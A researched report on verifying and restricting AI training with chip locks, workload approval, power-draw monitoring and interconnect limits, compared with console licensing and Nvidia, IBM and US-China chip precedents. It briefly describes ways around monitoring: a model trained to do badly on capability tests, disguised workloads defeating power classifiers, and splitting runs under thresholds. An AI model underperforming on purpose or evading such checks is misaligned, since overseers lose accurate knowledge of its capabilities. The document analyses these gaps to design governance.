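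Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat workload approval, in which a verifier signs for each job in advance, as a finer-grained operating licence. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take two to five years to develop. They also warn that the verifier may struggle to approve jobs without substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which governments in some of the futures they consider would guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

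Much of the work on this problem therefore looks for ways to recognise a job without reading its code.

### Signing a program or a weights file

The most exact kind of approval uses the same fingerprint check as a phone update. An authority could certify one model on one type of server and issue the code for it, and the chips would run nothing else. A developer who wanted to keep the model secret could submit only its fingerprint, which is all the chip needs for the check, but the authority would then be signing something it had not seen.

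The same approved training program can produce a translator or a hacking tool, depending on the data it reads, so the signature would have to cover the data and settings too.

Weights are harder to sign because training keeps changing them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Suppose an authority tests the model and signs a 256-bit fingerprint of the file. The developer then trains the model for one more step, which took Meta about 6.2 seconds by Scher and Thiergart's estimate. Nearly all the weights change very slightly, but about half the bits of the fingerprint change, as they would if the developer had substituted a different model. The chip rejects the file, and the mismatch doesn't show how much the weights changed.

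At that pace, an 11.6-day training run would produce about 161,000 versions of the weights. The authority could not test them all, so its approval would have to cover a class of changes. That class could be all the weights that a given program produces from a given starting file and dataset within a stated number of steps. A secure processor like the one in FlexHEG could check each version against the one before.

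The class is harder to define for a finished model. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it run faster, which changes nearly every number but barely affects the model's behaviour. A short round of fine-tuning may change the numbers less but remove the model's safeguards. A rule that allowed any small numerical change could therefore permit the fine-tuning and reject the rounding. Approving procedures, such as a particular rounding program, would make more sense.

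### Checking what the developer declares

An authority could also let developers declare their work and then check the declarations. Under a scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the operator declares whether each job is training or inference and which parts of the chips' memory hold the weights and the data. A secure processor can compare snapshots of the memory with the declaration. If the operator declared inference, the weights should be identical in snapshots taken an hour apart.

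Snapshots can miss what happens between them. An operator could also mix altered chips with unaltered ones in the same cluster. To prevent this, each unaltered chip could require the chips it works with to present a certificate signed by the verifier.

Another check is to repeat part of the work. The developer keeps saved copies of the weights, the training data and the settings, and a data centre that both sides trust re-runs a few segments to check that the results match. If 50 of a run's 1,000 segments are false and the data centre re-runs 50 chosen at random, it has about a 93 percent chance of picking at least one false segment. In principle, the verifier learns only whether the segments matched, but the trusted data centre handles everything the developer most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for the re-running method and one to six for a data centre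 that rival governments would both trust.

Even an honest declaration can leave chip time unexplained. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be repeated calculations or a second model trained with half as many operations as the first.

Both checks find violations after they have begun. To make permission depend on them, the authority would have to refuse the next licence to a developer who failed. A violation could therefore continue after it was found, until the current licence expired.

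Petrie and colleagues suggest having the chips test the model. During training, FlexHEG devices would run capability tests at intervals and stop the training once the model's score passed a limit. The authority might see only the result. But a developer could train the model to do badly on purpose, which they describe as very difficult to prevent, especially without exposing the model's details.

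### Recognising training from outside the chip

An inspector who cannot see a chip's code can still measure its power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clipped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, the H100's successor, and recorded 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a similar result using readings the chip already produces, but an inspector would have to trust that the operator had not altered them.

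In April, Ansari could not cite any systematic tests of the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Researchers have since run some. The classifiers still work against most disguises, but their detection rate fell below half against the most effective ones.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector first records the chip doing its declared work, then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

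If that rate held for every chip, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it comes from one alarm, and an inspector could ignore an alarm from a single chip in a job that used thousands. But the test also used only one chip and a very small model, with 168 million weights. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the first recording, the monitor can miss later training.

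Power readings reveal much less than code does, although Scher and Thiergart point out that the inspector needs temporary access to the code to know that the first recording is genuine. Training can also show up in the power draw of a whole building. The chips in a large run typically calculate at the same time and then exchange results at the same time, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled such a site and concluded that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern, and that hiding it would be expensive. The pattern should be weaker when training does not keep the chips in step.

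### Limiting the links between chips

A different approach is to arrange the hardware so that large training runs are impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

In training a large model, each group of chips usually works on its own batch of data, then exchanges its proposed changes to the weights with the other groups. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means sending and receiving about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. Inference only requires transferring the text going in and out. A group reading prompts might take in 40,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, which is 85 kilobytes at 17 bits per token.

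Newer training methods exchange results less often and compress them. Scher and Thiergart allow for each of these changes cutting the data exchanged a hundredfold, then set a limit that would still make a run using both about 100 times slower.

| Traffic in each direction for a group of 128 chips | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with a 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 megabytes |
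| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Inference on text | 85 kilobytes |

The approver sees cables, network equipment and security camera footage, but no code. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible within two years, because it needs no new AI chips.

The limit would also slow permitted work. Loading Llama's weights under it would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to open a faster link, perhaps once every 48 hours. The slow links might not have enough bandwidth for images and video.

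It would do little about fine-tuning. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, one group of 128 H100s running alone at peak speed could fine-tune it with 1 percent as many operations in about 90 days, or with a tenth of a percent in about nine days.

The gap between training and inference may also shrink. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates runs spread over many small, poorly connected sites, building on methods that let each site take many training steps between exchanges with the others. Developers also increasingly have a model attempt tasks and then train it on the successful attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, which the slow links are designed to allow, and it could eventually make up most of the computation in a run. Ansari warns that rules may stop being able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, and finds no comprehensive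 framework for governing inference.

### Blocking or slowing particular functions

Firmware could also block certain uses, as Nvidia tried to do with its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that cannot be used to train a model in a group of more than 16 chips. Sixteen H100s running at their theoretical peak would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations. The authority would learn almost nothing about the customer's work, because the rule concerns only the size of the job and whether it is training.

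The weak point is recognising training from inside the chip. An obvious target is backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. But it uses much the same arithmetic as inference, and Scher and Thiergart think blocking it may be impossible. If it can be done, they expect developers would have to write all their programs with approved software libraries. They estimate that development would take two to 15 years.

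*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes on-chip memory controls that slow a chip selectively instead of stopping it. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, reducing one shared memory to an eighth of its size cut the speed at which the chip read prompts by up to 80 percent but barely affected the speed at which it wrote answers. Making that memory respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of answers. The controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra storage circuits and settle within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.

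The simulations covered only inference, so they do not show that a chip could slow training without slowing inference. Training involves much of the same computation as reading prompts, so a control that slowed one would probably slow the other. An 80 percent cut would also only stretch an 11.6-day training run to 58 days. Ma and colleagues leave it to others to work out when to trigger the slowdown, which would require recognising the job.

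### How many approvals would a laboratory need?

AI laboratories start far more jobs than their few famous models suggest. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 28,000 training jobs in one week on a single cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) uses an older record from another company's language-model cluster, which lists 664,000 jobs over about six months, or about 25,000 a week.

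If every job needed approval, the authority would receive a request from the ByteDance cluster about every 22 seconds, day and night. If each request took a reviewer an hour, the authority would need 700 reviewers. By comparison, Nintendo's American licensees in 1988 could together release about three games a week.

A size threshold would remove most of this work. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, found that small jobs were the most numerous but large jobs used most of the chip time, as earlier studies had found elsewhere. If 1 percent of the 28,000 weekly jobs were large enough to need review, seven people could handle the resulting 280 a week.

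But engineers keep changing large jobs after they start. One ByteDance job on 4,864 chips restarted 26 times in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging, and received six further updates without a full restart. A restart after a hardware failure could reuse the old signature. If the debugging restarts and updates each brought new code, the job would have needed 16 approvals in less than a day. If a tenth of the 280 large jobs had one such day, the week's total would rise to about 730 approvals.

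These counts largely predate AI agents that run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, though OpenAI published no absolute count. If agents launched as many experiments per day of work as people do, launches would roughly quadruple, to 115,000 a week on a cluster like ByteDance's, with about 3,000 above the threshold. Chip supply may keep the number lower, but agent use has grown fast. OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day.

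Delay might bother a laboratory more than the paperwork. Large ByteDance jobs typically took six or seven minutes to start, so even a one-day review would make the wait before each debugging attempt about 200 times longer. To avoid this, an authority would have to sign most requests automatically and inspect a sample afterwards. In practice, it would then be approving the laboratory and a budget, and could punish false declarations.

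A threshold also gives developers a reason to divide a large run into small ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that job size is a useful signal when one determined operator controls all the jobs. The authority would need at least an automatic record of the small jobs, so it could add up the ones that continued training the same model.

OpenAI's experience with its own restrictions suggests that a rule against one kind of model would not reduce total computing by much. In August, the company required its Astra models to run in more secure research environments. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that decline. OpenAI could enforce the requirement because it controls its own systems.

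### Approving a model for use

A finished model is the closest thing in AI to the prototype that Nintendo's reviewers received, because evaluators can test it. A protected area of the chip could fingerprint the weights and code during the test and again when the model is in service, to show that the fingerprints match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to four years, though they are unsure whether existing chips are secure enough.

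This check does not stop a copy from running on a chip without the lock. Petrie and colleagues propose that FlexHEG devices encrypt weights before releasing them, so that only other approved devices can decrypt them, and only with the required safeguards in place. A government could then use a foreign company's model in private without being able to copy it or remove its protections. Encryption does not affect copies of the weights that the developer has already published or someone has already stolen.

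Customers also adapt models to their own purposes. Some fine-tune the whole model, which produces a new fingerprint. Others load an adapter, a small extra set of weights that changes the model's behaviour but not the original file. The original's fingerprint would still match, so the approval has to cover all the weights the chip loads. If a thousand companies each adapt an approved model, the authority must either review a thousand variants or approve a method of adaptation in advance, without knowing what data each company will use.

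Chip locks may not affect small models, since many run on laptops. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that limits on training work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit stay harmless. Better training methods make both conditions less likely to hold. The paper considers capping the memory of unmonitored clusters in response. That cap might have to fall as small models improved, and each reduction would bring more people under supervision.

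Even when an approved model runs on an approved chip, the harm can depend on the request. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its systems or help an attacker break into them, using the same weights and code. Nintendo's reviewers faced less of this problem because a cartridge held the same game in every home. The FlexHEG safeguards can accompany a model and block some requests, but somebody has to decide which requests to block and how to recognise them.

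*Resourced Authority* proposes renewing an AI agent's approval each period. People affected by the agent would spend a special currency to support or oppose it, and the chips would receive a new licence only if support exceeded opposition by a set margin. The formula gives more weight to many people spending a little than to a few spending the same total. Five supporters who spend 4 units each score (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 units scores 36, so the supporters prevail although they spent less in total. If the agent caused harm in one period, people could vote against it in the next. For catastrophic or irreversible harm, the scheme relies instead on a fixed safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

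## Have chip makers already restricted what their chips are used for?

Chip makers have restricted what customers may do with their products for more than twenty years, usually to protect their prices. Nvidia once designed its graphics cards to slow down when they detected a particular job, which is the closest any vendor has come to the workload rules in the previous section. Other restrictions have relied on contracts, discounts and fees.

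### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy new graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners competed by guessing, and each card made millions of guesses a second. Owners earned money roughly in proportion to this speed, called the hash rate. Halving a card's hash rate cut its mining income by about half but didn't slow down games.

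In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a new card, the RTX 3060, with its Ethereum hash rate cut by about half. The driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum mining. Nvidia said it wanted to get cards to gamers. It also announced a separate line of processors for miners, as XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver* recounts, so the limit helped it sell different products to the two groups. Nvidia did not limit cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, which also reported that the driver "cannot be hacked".

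Within a month, Nvidia gave developers a test driver without the mining limit, and most RTX 3060s that used it mined at full speed with no hacking needed.

In May Nvidia released a stronger version of the limit. The firmware on revised cards would not work with drivers older than a certain release, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*. This is a form of the rollback protection that AI chips use. Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards from late May, according to its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Its partners labelled these cards "Lite Hash Rate" so that buyers could identify them. The most expensive card in the series, the RTX 3090, had no limit.

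The stronger version of the limit held for less than three months. In August 2021 the mining software company NiceHash restored about 70 percent of full speed, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports. An unrestricted RTX 3080 made about 98 million guesses a second, so the limit now reduced its speed by about 29 million guesses a second instead of 49 million. NiceHash announced full speed on most of the limited models on 7 May 2022, a date confirmed by The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). NiceHash took longer to get two newer cards, which had a revised limiter, back to 90 percent.

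Nvidia released another driver later that month that cut mining speed back to about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack*. The driver affected only owners who installed it, and miners had no reason to. The contest between Nvidia and miners stopped mattering in September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it verified transactions and stopped paying miners.

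It is unclear whether the limit helped gamers. The Block notes that graphics card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, but that could have been because mining was becoming less profitable. Even a partial limit should have put some miners off, since a card that mines 30 percent more slowly is worth less to them.

Ethereum mining was also easier for Nvidia to recognise than AI training would be. Every Ethereum miner ran the same published calculation, which hardly changed, whereas AI developers constantly rewrite their training programs. However, NiceHash had a strong reason to unlock Nvidia's cards because it had a whole industry of paying users, and one piece of software worked on every card of a given model. Few companies would have as strong a reason to unlock AI chips openly, and those that did would be easier to sue.

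### What Nvidia's licences forbid

Nvidia's most durable restriction is a clause in the driver licence for its gaming cards. The Register (2018) found the clause on 3 January 2018 and noted that it was missing from a copy of the licence from 31 December. In July 2026 the licence on Nvidia's site still stated that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception for blockchain processing. The licence therefore allowed data centres to mine cryptocurrency on gaming cards even while Nvidia was slowing those cards down when they mined.

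Nvidia said it had not built its GeForce and Titan gaming cards for data centres. Data Center Dynamics reported that many customers thought the company wanted to make them buy its similar but more expensive Tesla cards. Both explanations could be true, but the exception for blockchain processing weakens Nvidia's explanation, because mining also puts a card under heavy load day and night.

The clause restricts only the driver, but the card is of little use for AI without the driver. If a customer breaks the terms, the licence ends automatically and the customer must destroy every copy of the software. Nvidia may also suspend the licence of a customer that takes part in any legal proceeding against Nvidia. A cloud company that openly rented out gaming cards would risk its relationship with its main supplier, much as a Nintendo licensee risked its cartridge allocation by publishing for Sega.

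Nvidia has no technical check on where a card is installed, so the clause is little evidence of what happens in the data centres of companies that don't fear a lawsuit. The assembly lines mentioned earlier, which converted gaming cards for AI work, openly went against it.

Another clause covers CUDA, the software used to write programs for Nvidia's chips. It bars customers from reverse-engineering the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia added the clause to the terms that install with CUDA 11.6 and later versions, and credited a software engineer known as Longhorn with noticing it. The clause was probably aimed at ZLUDA, a project to run CUDA programs on other companies' chips, and at Chinese chip designers trying to do something similar.

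This clause makes it harder to move a program from an Nvidia chip to another company's chip, as Nintendo's two-year exclusivity rule did with games and other consoles. Unlike a console lock, it doesn't stop anyone from running a program on an Nvidia chip. It is also narrower than Nintendo's rule, because a developer who has the original source code can rewrite it for an AMD chip without translating anything that Nvidia's tools produced.

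American courts have enforced some terms like these. Accolade won because studying Sega's cartridges was fair use, but it had not signed an agreement not to study them. In the 2005 case over Blizzard's online games, the programmers had accepted licence terms that banned reverse-engineering the software, and the appeals court enforced those terms.

### IBM's discount processors

IBM's mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use to process transactions, offer the clearest precedent for a chip that may run only certain kinds of work. A customer buys general processors and pays monthly software fees that rise with the amount of work those processors do. Since the early 2000s IBM has also sold speciality processors, which, according to eWeek, cost much less and don't attract the same fees. The IFL runs Linux, the zAAP was for Java programs, and the zIIP runs certain database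 and other work. IBM wanted to attract newer kinds of work that customers might otherwise have run on cheaper machines.

IBM's speciality processors are physically the same as its general ones. IBM's configuration and operating system direct eligible work to them, and the contract forbids any other work. IBM's *Authorized Use Table* (2012) lists the eligible workloads for each type of processor. The restriction applies regardless of who wrote the program, and it covers machines acquired from someone other than IBM.

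In 2009 Neon Enterprise Software released zPrime, a mainframe program that let customers move ordinary work onto the cheaper processors. Neon said this could save a customer millions of dollars a year. IBM objected, and Neon sued IBM in Texas for unfair competition, alleging that IBM was trying to crush it by threatening to sue customers over their contracts.

Neon settled its lawsuit with IBM on 31 May 2011, accepting a permanent injunction against selling, installing or renewing zPrime (Taft, 2011, *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM*). It also agreed to end its customers' existing licences, hand the source code to IBM once they had stopped using the product, and destroy its own copies (Vanderford, 2011, *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM*). By then zPrime had saved its users tens of millions of dollars in fees. Less than two months later, according to Courthouse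 News, IBM went back to court for documents it said it needed to check Neon's compliance.

IBM's restriction therefore had a gap for about two years, until a contract closed it. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether IBM could lawfully dictate what customers ran on processors they had paid for. Neon may have settled only because it could no longer afford to litigate.

IBM had advantages that Nvidia lacked in 2021. It knew who owned each machine, by serial number, and those owners relied on it for software, repairs and upgrades. It also presented the restriction as a discount. A bank that wanted to run other software could do so on a general processor at the ordinary price, so few customers needed to break the rule to get their work done.

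### Software that Nvidia sells by the chip

Nvidia also charges for some software by the number of chips it runs on. Its main package for companies, Nvidia AI Enterprise, contains tools for building and running AI models. In February 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, told investors that the price was $4,500 per chip per year. Over five years that comes to $22,500, more than half the price of a $40,000 chip.

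Nvidia's enterprise licence limits customers to the terms attached to each product's part number and makes their use conditional on paying the fees. Trial copies carry narrower rights. The fee doesn't depend on what the customer computes, so a company owes the same for a chip used to answer customer-service questions as for one used to train a new model. Unlike a console royalty, the fee is also optional, because CUDA is free and a developer can run an AI model on an Nvidia chip with free software written by others.

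One of these products, Nvidia's virtual GPU software, does check for permission. It lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside a real one, share a chip. Each virtual machine has to obtain a licence from a server, and its performance drops if it can't. This is very close in form to an operating licence, and businesses have put up with it for years. But the check is in the software, the customer can run the licence server, and someone who uses the whole chip without virtual machines never encounters the check. Intel On Demand, described earlier, puts a similar check into the processor, but neither product examines the customer's work.

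### The government's share of sales to China

Since 2025, the US government has collected, or at least claimed, a payment on each AI chip Nvidia sells to China. That April it barred Nvidia from shipping the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the leftover stock and orders. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) recounts that the government relented in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

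No regulation required the 15 percent share. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia described it as something officials expected and warned that it might lead to litigation. The share also raised little. By late October 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library (2025), a summary of its quarterly filing. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million.

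The present rate is 25 percent and applies to the more powerful H200, which the administration agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell to vetted Chinese customers. On 1 December 2026, Huang told two House committees that President Trump had started at 50 percent, Huang had suggested 15, and Trump had settled on 25, which Huang accepted. Huang said he would pay the same rate on Blackwell, a newer chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China, if the government allowed its sale and asked for it.

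The government gave this share a firmer legal basis in January 2026. A Commerce Department rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product as a condition of H200 sales, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Because the chips come from Taiwan, they must enter the United States for testing on their way to China, and the government can charge a tariff when they do. Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February* reports that H200s face a 25 percent tariff. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution lets Congress tax imports but not exports. Huang called the payment a licensing fee for inspecting the technology.

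The US government has approved far more chips for sale to China than it has been paid for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000, including nearly 580,000 H200s. If each H200 sold for $30,000, a quarter of the revenue from 580,000 would be about $4.4 billion.

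Actual sales have been tiny. In July an American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia then disclosed that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, according to *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (BigGo Finance, 2026). Nvidia (2026) told the securities regulator that this revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July, so the H200 sales were below $890 million and a 25 percent share of them would be below about $223 million. Chinese officials had first blocked the imports and then let in only small quantities. Nvidia wrote off $400 million of surplus H200 stock.

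In these deals, Nvidia is like a Nintendo licensee. It needs approval before it can sell, pays on each unit, and bears the loss on stock it can't sell. If the government collects its share as a tariff, Nvidia also pays before the chip reaches the buyer, as licensees did with Nintendo's royalty. Unlike Nintendo, the government gets nothing for approved chips that Nvidia never ships.

The government can limit quantity and charge a fee, which are two of Nintendo's four powers. It can also refuse a buyer, but it cannot refuse a program or judge what the program does. Once a chip is in Shenzhen, its owner can train any model on it, and a higher fee would not change that.

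The payment may even weaken control, because the government earns more by approving more sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said of the 2025 deal that the country should not gamble with its national security to raise revenue. Nintendo also earned more by approving more games, but a flood of bad ones would have hurt its own console. The Treasury receives its share immediately, while the harm from a chip in the wrong hands might come years later and fall on someone else. The sums so far are probably too small to sway anyone, but $4.4 billion might not be.

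### Which restrictions lasted

Contractual restrictions have lasted longer than the technical limit on mining. Nvidia's data-centre clause is almost nine years old, and IBM has been selling restricted processors for more than two decades, but the better version of the mining limit held at full strength for less than three months. The comparison is not quite fair, because a clause can stay in a contract while people ignore it, whereas everyone could see the mining limit fail.

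The kind of customer explains much of the difference. Miners bought cards in shops, could remain anonymous, and earned more for every hour they ran the cards without the limit. IBM had few customers, and they had contracts to lose. When a tool for breaking the rules appeared, IBM could threaten those customers directly and had only one small company to defeat. Contract terms might similarly hold large cloud companies to a rule on training runs even if the lock in the chip were weak, but only the lock would restrain smugglers, as with the miners.

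IBM's rule lasted partly because the restricted processor was cheaper, so customers gained from it. A vendor could do the same with AI chips by selling a discounted version for inference under a contract forbidding large training runs. Developers who wanted to do such runs would pay full price for an unrestricted chip. This would help the vendor's income but restrain only developers who could not afford the full price.

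Each of these restrictions also earned or protected money for the company that enforced it. IBM pursued Neon because zPrime was costing it fees. Nvidia kept updating its mining limit while it had a separate product to sell to miners, and its data-centre clause steers customers to its more expensive chips. A limit on dangerous training runs would instead cost Nvidia sales to some of its largest customers, so none of these cases shows that a vendor would enforce it as vigorously.

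## Where do AI chips differ from game consoles?

Two differences weaken the comparison most. Nintendo earned money on every game it approved, while a chip vendor earns its money when it sells the chip. Nintendo's lock also restrained outside publishers, who had not bought the console, while a chip vendor's lock would restrain the buyer. Most of the other differences also make a gatekeeper's job harder, though data centres are easier to inspect than homes.

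| | Game console | AI chip | Effect on a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A cartridge, made after approval | A file, run on a chip made earlier | Hurts, except that a permission can expire |
| Who is locked out | An outside publisher | The vendor's own customer | Hurts |
| When the money comes | With each game | When the chip is sold | Hurts |
| Market | One dominant seller, millions of buyers | One leading seller, a few huge buyers, several rivals | Hurts |
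| Likely attacker | A household or a small publisher | A company or a state | Hurts |
| Where the machines are | Homes | Mostly large data centres | Helps |

### A cartridge and a file

Nintendo made each cartridge only after approving the game, so it could refuse, count and charge at a single point.

The owner of an AI chip decides what to run on it after it is made, often choosing a model that did not exist at the time. Unlike a console maker with its games, the chip vendor never handles the model. Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes and can be copied over a ten-gigabit network link in about 11 minutes, and the copy works as well as the original.

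For AI chips, the nearest equivalents to making a game cartridge are making the chip and issuing an operating licence. Chips are physical, and few companies can make advanced ones, so a vendor or a government can decide who gets them, but this doesn't control what the owners compute. A licence could cover a particular job, but it is just a short signed message that costs nothing to produce, so it restricts use only until someone bypasses the chip's lock.

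One advantage of a licence over a cartridge is that it can expire. If Nintendo regretted approving a game, it could stop making copies, but the ones already in people's homes kept working. An authority that regretted approving a training run could withhold the next licence.

Nvidia may also acquire something like a games shop. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a popular site where developers publish model weights, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. The owner of such a site can refuse to host a model, but it can't recall copies already downloaded, and the developer can post the file elsewhere.

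### Locking out the customer

Nintendo's lock stood between households that had bought the console and publishers that wanted to sell them games. Most households had little reason to notice it. Publishers accepted it to reach those households, and were much less interested before many households owned the console. *PONG* reports that Nintendo had signed only four outside developers, all Japanese, by the launch of the NES. The large American developers preferred to write for home computers, but began to sign up as Nintendo's market share climbed towards 90 percent.

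A console license lets a developer sell to the console's owners, but Nvidia's approval would bring an AI developer no new customers, because people use chatbots over the internet and don't know or care which company made the chips. The developer would gain only the use of a machine that it or its cloud company had already paid for, so it would seem to have little reason to seek approval voluntarily.

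Buyers of AI chips often write the software too. Meta buys chips for its own data centres and trains its own models on them, so it plays the role of both the household that bought a console and the publisher that made the games. It also employs engineers who know the chips well. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company owns them and would care about a lock far more than a household did, because a lock could reduce what it can rent out.

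The vendor has some hold over these customers because they want next year's chips. Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that supply was constrained. In a shortage, a vendor can serve customers that break its rules last. That threat doesn't depend on a lock, but it weakens when supply catches up.

### The money arrives at the sale

Before Atari, according to *PONG*, computer makers gave software away to sell more hardware, where they made their profit. Atari reversed this model. Nvidia's business looks more like that of the old computer makers, since CUDA is free and the chips are very profitable. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, meaning that share of revenue was left after the cost of making its products. At that margin, a $30,000 chip would leave about $22,400 for research, other expenses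 and profit.

Nintendo had a reason to go after Atari Games because it lost royalties on unlicensed games. Nvidia has no similar financial reason to stop unapproved training runs, since it loses no money on them and they may lead customers to order more chips.

A vendor might still be able to charge for use. If a chip costs $30,000 and its owner uses it 70 percent of the time for four years, it runs for about 24,500 hours and costs $1.22 per hour of use, not counting electricity. A 10 percent fee would add about 12 cents an hour and bring in $3,000 over the four years.

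The vendor could collect the same $3,000 by selling the chip for $33,000. It would not need a meter, a licence server or a lock, and it would get the money sooner. If it values money a year from now about 10 percent less than money today, the toll would have to be nearly 15 cents an hour to match the higher price.

A toll also discourages use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which costs about 6 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Once the owner has bought the chip, any job worth more than 6 cents an hour is worth running. A toll of 12 cents an hour would raise that threshold to 18 cents. Buyers would expect this and pay less for the chip.

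### When a usage toll would still pay

A toll makes more sense when customers use their chips very differently and the vendor can't tell them apart. Suppose a second buyer would use the chip only 35 percent of the time, and each chip costs $7,500 to make. If an hour of use is worth $1.22 to both buyers, the chip is worth $30,000 to the first and $15,000 to the second.

| What the vendor does | Revenue | Cost of chips | Left over |
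|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at $30,000, to the first buyer only | $30,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
| Sells at $15,000, to both | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Gives both a chip and charges $1.22 an hour | $45,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |

This is why console makers sell cheap consoles and expensive games, and with these numbers that pricing raises the vendor's profit by a third. But cloud companies already serve the second buyer by renting out AI chips by the hour. While chips are scarce, the vendor can also sell all of them to heavy users, so it gains nothing by reaching light users.

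A toll could also help buyers who can't pay up front. One participant in an online forum discussion has proposed that Nvidia give its chips away and sell credit for using them, with each chip periodically contacting Nvidia for permission to do more work. The proposer argues that AI companies are much more short of capital than Nvidia is, and that aircraft engine makers have already moved from selling engines to renting them.

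Dozens to thousands of small circuits inside the chip, called "toll units", would enforce the credit. Each would have a counter that works much like the allowance in one of Petrie's security blocks. The units have to be inside the AI chip because an owner could record an approval signal from a separate chip and replay it indefinitely.

Another participant liked the idea because it would give Nvidia a business reason to make the lock hard to break, which is its biggest advantage. A vendor that lost 12 cents an hour on every cracked chip would assign good engineers to securing the lock, as console makers did.

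The scheme has technical gaps, some of which the proposer admits. A blob of solder across a counter might hold it permanently full, so the circuit would need a layout in which such crude damage blocks the chip. The size of each payment is also unclear. The proposal sets it at 10^15 arithmetic operations, which an H100 can do in about a second. But it also has the counter tick down with the clock, in which case a payment would last nearly six days, like Petrie's sample licence. Only the longer period looks practical for a large cluster.

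A licensing fee gives the vendor a reason to make sure customers pay, but not to care what they run. Someone doing a very large and dangerous training run would pay some of the highest fees.

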